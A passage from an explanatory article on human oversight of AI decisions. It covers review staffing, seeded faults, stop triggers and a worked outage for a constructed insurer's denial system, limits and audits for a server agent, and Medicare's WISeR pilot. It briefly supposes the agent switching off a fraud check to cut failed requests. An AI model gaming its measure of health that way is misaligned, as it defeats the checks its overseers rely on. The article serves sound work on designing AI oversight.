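A careful review takes nine minutes. Each shift has six hours of review time, and the insurer plans to fill 70 per cent of it, or 252 minutes. Each reviewer can therefore handle 28 cases, so 400 denials a day need 15 reviewers. Together they can review 420 cases a day, which covers the 400 denials and eight seeded faults and leaves room for 12 more.

With only 10 reviewers, the system may propose at most 280 denials a day (272 if the seeding continues), and software holds the rest. This can only be temporary, because the backlog grows by at least 120 claims a day and a patient is waiting for an answer on each one. The insurer could pay the held claims without review. But if the five missing reviewers would cost €400 a day each, hiring them is cheaper than paying the claims once those average more than about €17.

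The reviewer works through each case in this order:

1. She reads the claim, the policy and the medical record, which software retrieves from the original files.
2. She records whether to pay or deny, which policy clause decides it, and which page of the record supports her.
3. She sees the system's proposal and its reason.
4. She makes her decision, and may change her first answer.
5. She gives a reason in a sentence or two, whichever way she decides, so that overriding the system takes no extra paperwork.

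A weakness of this order is that the reviewer knows what the system proposed before she opens the file, because only proposed denials reach her. Filling the 12 free places with claims the system would pay would hardly help, because about 97 per cent of her cases would still be proposed denials. In the second step she therefore records a clause and a page, which she can't guess from the queue. If she would deny under one clause and the system under another, at least one of them has probably misread the claim.

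The insurer sends denial letters in a single batch at 5 p.m. Patients wait a few hours longer, but the insurer can withdraw a whole day's denials if it finds a problem.

### Reporting lines and seeded faults

The claims-cost department has a target for keeping payouts down, so nobody at the gate reports to it. The reviewers work for the chief medical officer, who appraises them and sets their fixed salaries. The supervisor and the accountable owner both work in the risk department. None of them has a target for denials.

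The insurer also has the systemic layer of oversight that Gaube and colleagues recommend. Every month, an analyst compares denial rates by hospital, diagnosis and age group.

An examiner who doesn't work with the reviewers prepares eight seeded faults a day. Each is an old claim that the insurer was right to pay, with a plausible but wrong denial attached. Software blocks the denial letter for these claims whatever the reviewer decides. Ruling out a 5 per cent miss rate takes 59 seeded faults. The team as a whole receives that many in eight working days, but a single reviewer takes more than five months to receive them.

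### The stop document

The insurer's page might read as follows, with people's names and telephone numbers beside the roles:

| Point | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who may stop the system | The claims supervisor on duty, or one of two deputies |
| What she may stop | All denials, one type of denial, or the whole system |
| When she must stop all denials | Reviewers reverse 15 denials within a block of 100 decisions; the system proposes more than 75 denials within a block of 500 claims; reviewers miss four of a day's eight seeded faults; or one denial letter leaves without a recorded human decision |
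| When she may stop | Whenever she judges serious harm to patients likely enough, without proof |
| Approval | She needs none, and nobody may order her to wait |
| Protection | A stop in good faith doesn't affect her pay or appraisal, and the hours don't count towards anyone's targets |
| Safe state | No denial letter leaves, including those already in the day's batch. The system still pays claims of up to €1,000. Staff decide larger and urgent claims by hand |
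| Whom she tells | The accountable owner within 15 minutes, and the chief medical officer the same day |
| Restart | Only the accountable owner may restart, in writing, once the cause is known, the corrected system has passed a test on 299 past claims of the affected kind, and reviewers have rejudged every denial since the fault began |

The limit of 15 reversals assumes that reviewers normally reverse about five denials in 100. If errors occur independently, a healthy system reaches 15 by chance in about one block in 7,400, or once in seven years at four blocks a day. A limit of 12 would detect a fault slightly sooner but would cause a needless stop about every 12 weeks.

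Unusually few reversals can also be a warning. *Human-In-The-Loop In AI Validation And Control* (Ballerini, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI that monitors clinical trials and rates a site as efficient because the site reports few side effects. A human reviewer knows that the site has changed investigators and that overworked staff aren't writing symptoms down. If the insurer's reversals fall from five in 100 to one in 100, the supervisor should check the catch rate on seeded faults before concluding that the system has improved.

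### One bad day

One Tuesday, a software update goes live before the office opens at 8:00. It changes how the system reads scanned referral letters, so it now treats many of them as missing. The system proposes 90 denials an hour instead of 50, and the extra 40 are all wrong.

At 8:20, a reviewer tells the supervisor that she has just found a "missing" letter in the file, and that a colleague has found another. The supervisor's screen shows 30 proposed denials where she would expect 17. She could stop the system now but decides to watch a little longer. Waiting does little harm because no letter leaves until 5 p.m. If letters went out immediately, she should stop the system at once.

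At 8:50, reviewers reverse a 15th denial after only 40 decisions. A minute later, the system proposes its 76th denial. Either event requires her to stop the system, and she does so at 8:52. She checks that the batch of letters is locked and calls the accountable owner. The head of claims costs asks her to wait until the vendor has looked into it, because the quarter closes on Friday. She points to the line that forbids anyone from ordering a delay.

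By then, the system has proposed 78 denials, about 37 of them wrong. Reviewers go back over the 25 denials they had approved and find four more errors before any of those four patients has received a letter.

Late in the morning, the vendor finds the cause and reinstalls the previous version. Staff run it on 299 old claims with scanned referral letters, and it doesn't report any letter as missing. The owner asks why the vendor's tests missed the fault and learns that they contained only typed letters. He approves the restart at 2 p.m. and adds a rule that every update must first process a full day of old claims.

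The stop leaves a backlog of about 250 proposed denials. The team has room for 12 extra reviews a day, so clearing the backlog would take about four weeks. The owner instead borrows five trained reviewers, who clear it in two days.

Careless reviewers who caught about 14 per cent of errors, like the testers in Anthropic's study, would have reversed only six or seven denials in 100, about as many as a careful team would reverse on an ordinary day. The number of proposed denials would still have triggered the stop, because it doesn't depend on the reviewers. But if a fault had replaced correct denials with wrong ones and left the total unchanged, neither that number nor the number of reversals would have revealed it. The first sign might then have been the reviewers missing seven of that evening's eight seeded faults.

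### An agent that is too fast for review

The second example, also constructed, is an agent that looks after 1,000 servers for an online shop. It restarts them, adds capacity and adjusts settings, about 2,000 times a day. At six minutes per change, the shop would need 48 reviewers, and customers might be unable to order while a request waited. The shop therefore sets limits beforehand and examines a sample afterwards:

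| | Insurer | Online shop |
|---|---|---|
| What waits for a person | Every denial | Only changes outside the envelope, such as deleting data or altering access rights |
| Speed limit | The reviewers' 420 places a day | 10 changes a minute, each on at most five servers |
| Usual way to stop | The supervisor acts on a trigger | Software cuts off the agent if failed customer requests double for 30 seconds |
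| Safe state | No denial letters leave | Separate software restores the last settings that worked |
| Human work | 15 reviewers judge every proposed denial | A supervisor is always on duty, and two auditors check 60 random changes a day |

The shop can lose 100 servers before customers notice. In the shop's slowest drill, the agent kept working for 90 seconds after the fault began. With five servers per change, a fault that took that long to stop would affect at most 75 servers at 10 changes a minute, but could affect 150 at 20 changes a minute.

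The automatic trigger detects only faults that customers notice. A change that exposes the customer database to the internet causes no failed requests, so security settings stay outside the envelope. Auditors also look for mistakes the trigger misses, checking 300 changes in a working week. If they find none, they can rule out an error rate of 1 per cent or more. An error rate just under 1 per cent would still mean almost 100 bad changes in 10,000, so a clean audit doesn't justify removing the other limits.

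Competition results suggest that machines can do some of this work unaided. Ghanem reports that in the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found 54 of 63 planted security flaws without human help. The organisers accepted patches for 68 per cent of those 54. That is impressive, but nearly a third of the flaws found did not get an accepted patch, and no customers depended on the software.

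The shop's accountable owner must also decide what counts as healthy. If the only measure is failed requests, the agent could reduce failures by switching off a slow fraud check.

### Which numbers rest on evidence?

Practical advice rarely supplies numbers. Ballerini, for example, recommends confidence thresholds as triggers for human intervention but doesn't suggest any values. Most of the figures in the two examples are assumptions, or arithmetic based on assumptions:

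| Choice | Basis |
|---|---|
| Nine minutes per review | Assumption, which the insurer must replace by timing careful reviews |
| 70 per cent utilisation | Judgement about how much slack to keep for absences and busy hours |
| First judgement before the proposal | Buçinca's online experiment, which involved nutrition, not insurance |
| Separate reporting lines | Engineering standards and bank guidance, without a measured effect on catch rates |
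| 59 seeded faults | Arithmetic, once the insurer has chosen a 5 per cent miss rate and 95 per cent confidence |
| 15 reversals in 100 | Arithmetic from an assumed normal rate, plus a judgement about how many needless stops are tolerable |
| 75 denials in 500 claims, four missed faults, €1,000 | Judgement |
| 10 changes a minute | Arithmetic from invented drill results and spare capacity |

Review time affects the cost most. If careful reviews take 12 minutes, each reviewer can handle 21 cases and the insurer needs 20 reviewers instead of 15. If it keeps 15 and tells them to hurry, it has changed the gate without testing the change.

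### A real gate in Medicare

Medicare, the US government's health insurance mainly for older people, has been testing a similar gate since January 2026. In a pilot called WISeR, six technology companies, each covering one state, use AI to check requests for treatments such as steroid injections for back pain. The *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, requires a clinician to review a request before the company refuses it. Approvals don't require this review, so the gate is in the same place as the constructed insurer's.

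WISeR is better than the constructed gate in one respect. A doctor whose request fails can resubmit it any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician who has relevant expertise. The treating doctor may know something that isn't in the file, and the constructed gate has no step for adding it.

The payment rules are much worse for independence, because the company earns money for each refusal that stands and nothing for an approval. CMS starts with the average cost of the treatment in the area and subtracts a share for savings that Medicare already made before the pilot. The company receives 25 per cent of the rest, multiplied by a quality score of 90 to 100 per cent. For a $2,000 treatment with a 10 per cent reduction, that is $450 with the best quality score and $405 with the worst.

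CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that the rules discourage wrong refusals. The company loses the payment if a resubmission or appeal succeeds, and must handle every resubmission at its own expense. CMS also audits decisions and can demand corrective plans, withhold money or expel a company. These are real deterrents, but losing the payment only cancels the gain from the refusal. A refusal with a 50 per cent chance of being overturned is still worth $225 to the company on average, before the cost of handling resubmissions. The guide sets the company's income but not its clinicians' salaries, so the pressure on an individual reviewer depends on the employer.

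CMS expects decisions within three days, or two in urgent cases. Its guide includes no minimum time per case, no limit on a clinician's workload, no seeded faults and no rule for halting a faulty AI system. The companies' agreements with CMS, which take precedence over the guide, could contain such terms. EFF, a digital rights group, sued CMS for records about the pilot. According to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*, the records show that within three months CMS had asked at least four of the six companies for information or corrective plans over complaints about delays, technical failures and poor communication.

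The pilot has reduced the amount of treatment patients receive. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes a study that compared the six states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, steroid injections fell by 15.0 per cent and the other treatments covered by the pilot by 19.5 per cent. Hannah Neprash, one of the researchers, said they can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

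Some of the missing treatments may only have been delayed. Fierce Healthcare's *AI-powered prior authorizations for Medicare have greatly delayed care* covers a senator's report based on data from 16 hospitals in Washington state. Procedures that used to be approved within about two weeks took four to eight weeks under WISeR. If every provider had the same extra delay of two to six weeks, 8 to 23 per cent of the treatments due in a 26-week period would take place after it ended, even if none were refused. The hospitals have a stake in the issue and may not be typical, so this is a possibility to check against data from later months, when postponed treatments should appear.

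WISeR also has a kind of envelope, in which a provider can skip these checks after submitting at least 10 requests and having 90 per cent approved. This rewards providers with good records and shortens the queue, but 10 requests is a very small sample. If only 70 per cent of a provider's requests deserve approval, it still has a 15 per cent chance of getting at least nine out of 10 approved, even if the reviewers make no mistakes. The company can then ask an exempt provider for at most 10 sets of records a year. If all 10 are in order, up to about a quarter of the provider's claims could still be improper.

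CMS could learn more by adding old requests to the companies' queues after independent clinicians have agreed on the correct answer to each. With 59 requests per company, or 354 in total, CMS could measure how often each company refuses care that Medicare should cover.
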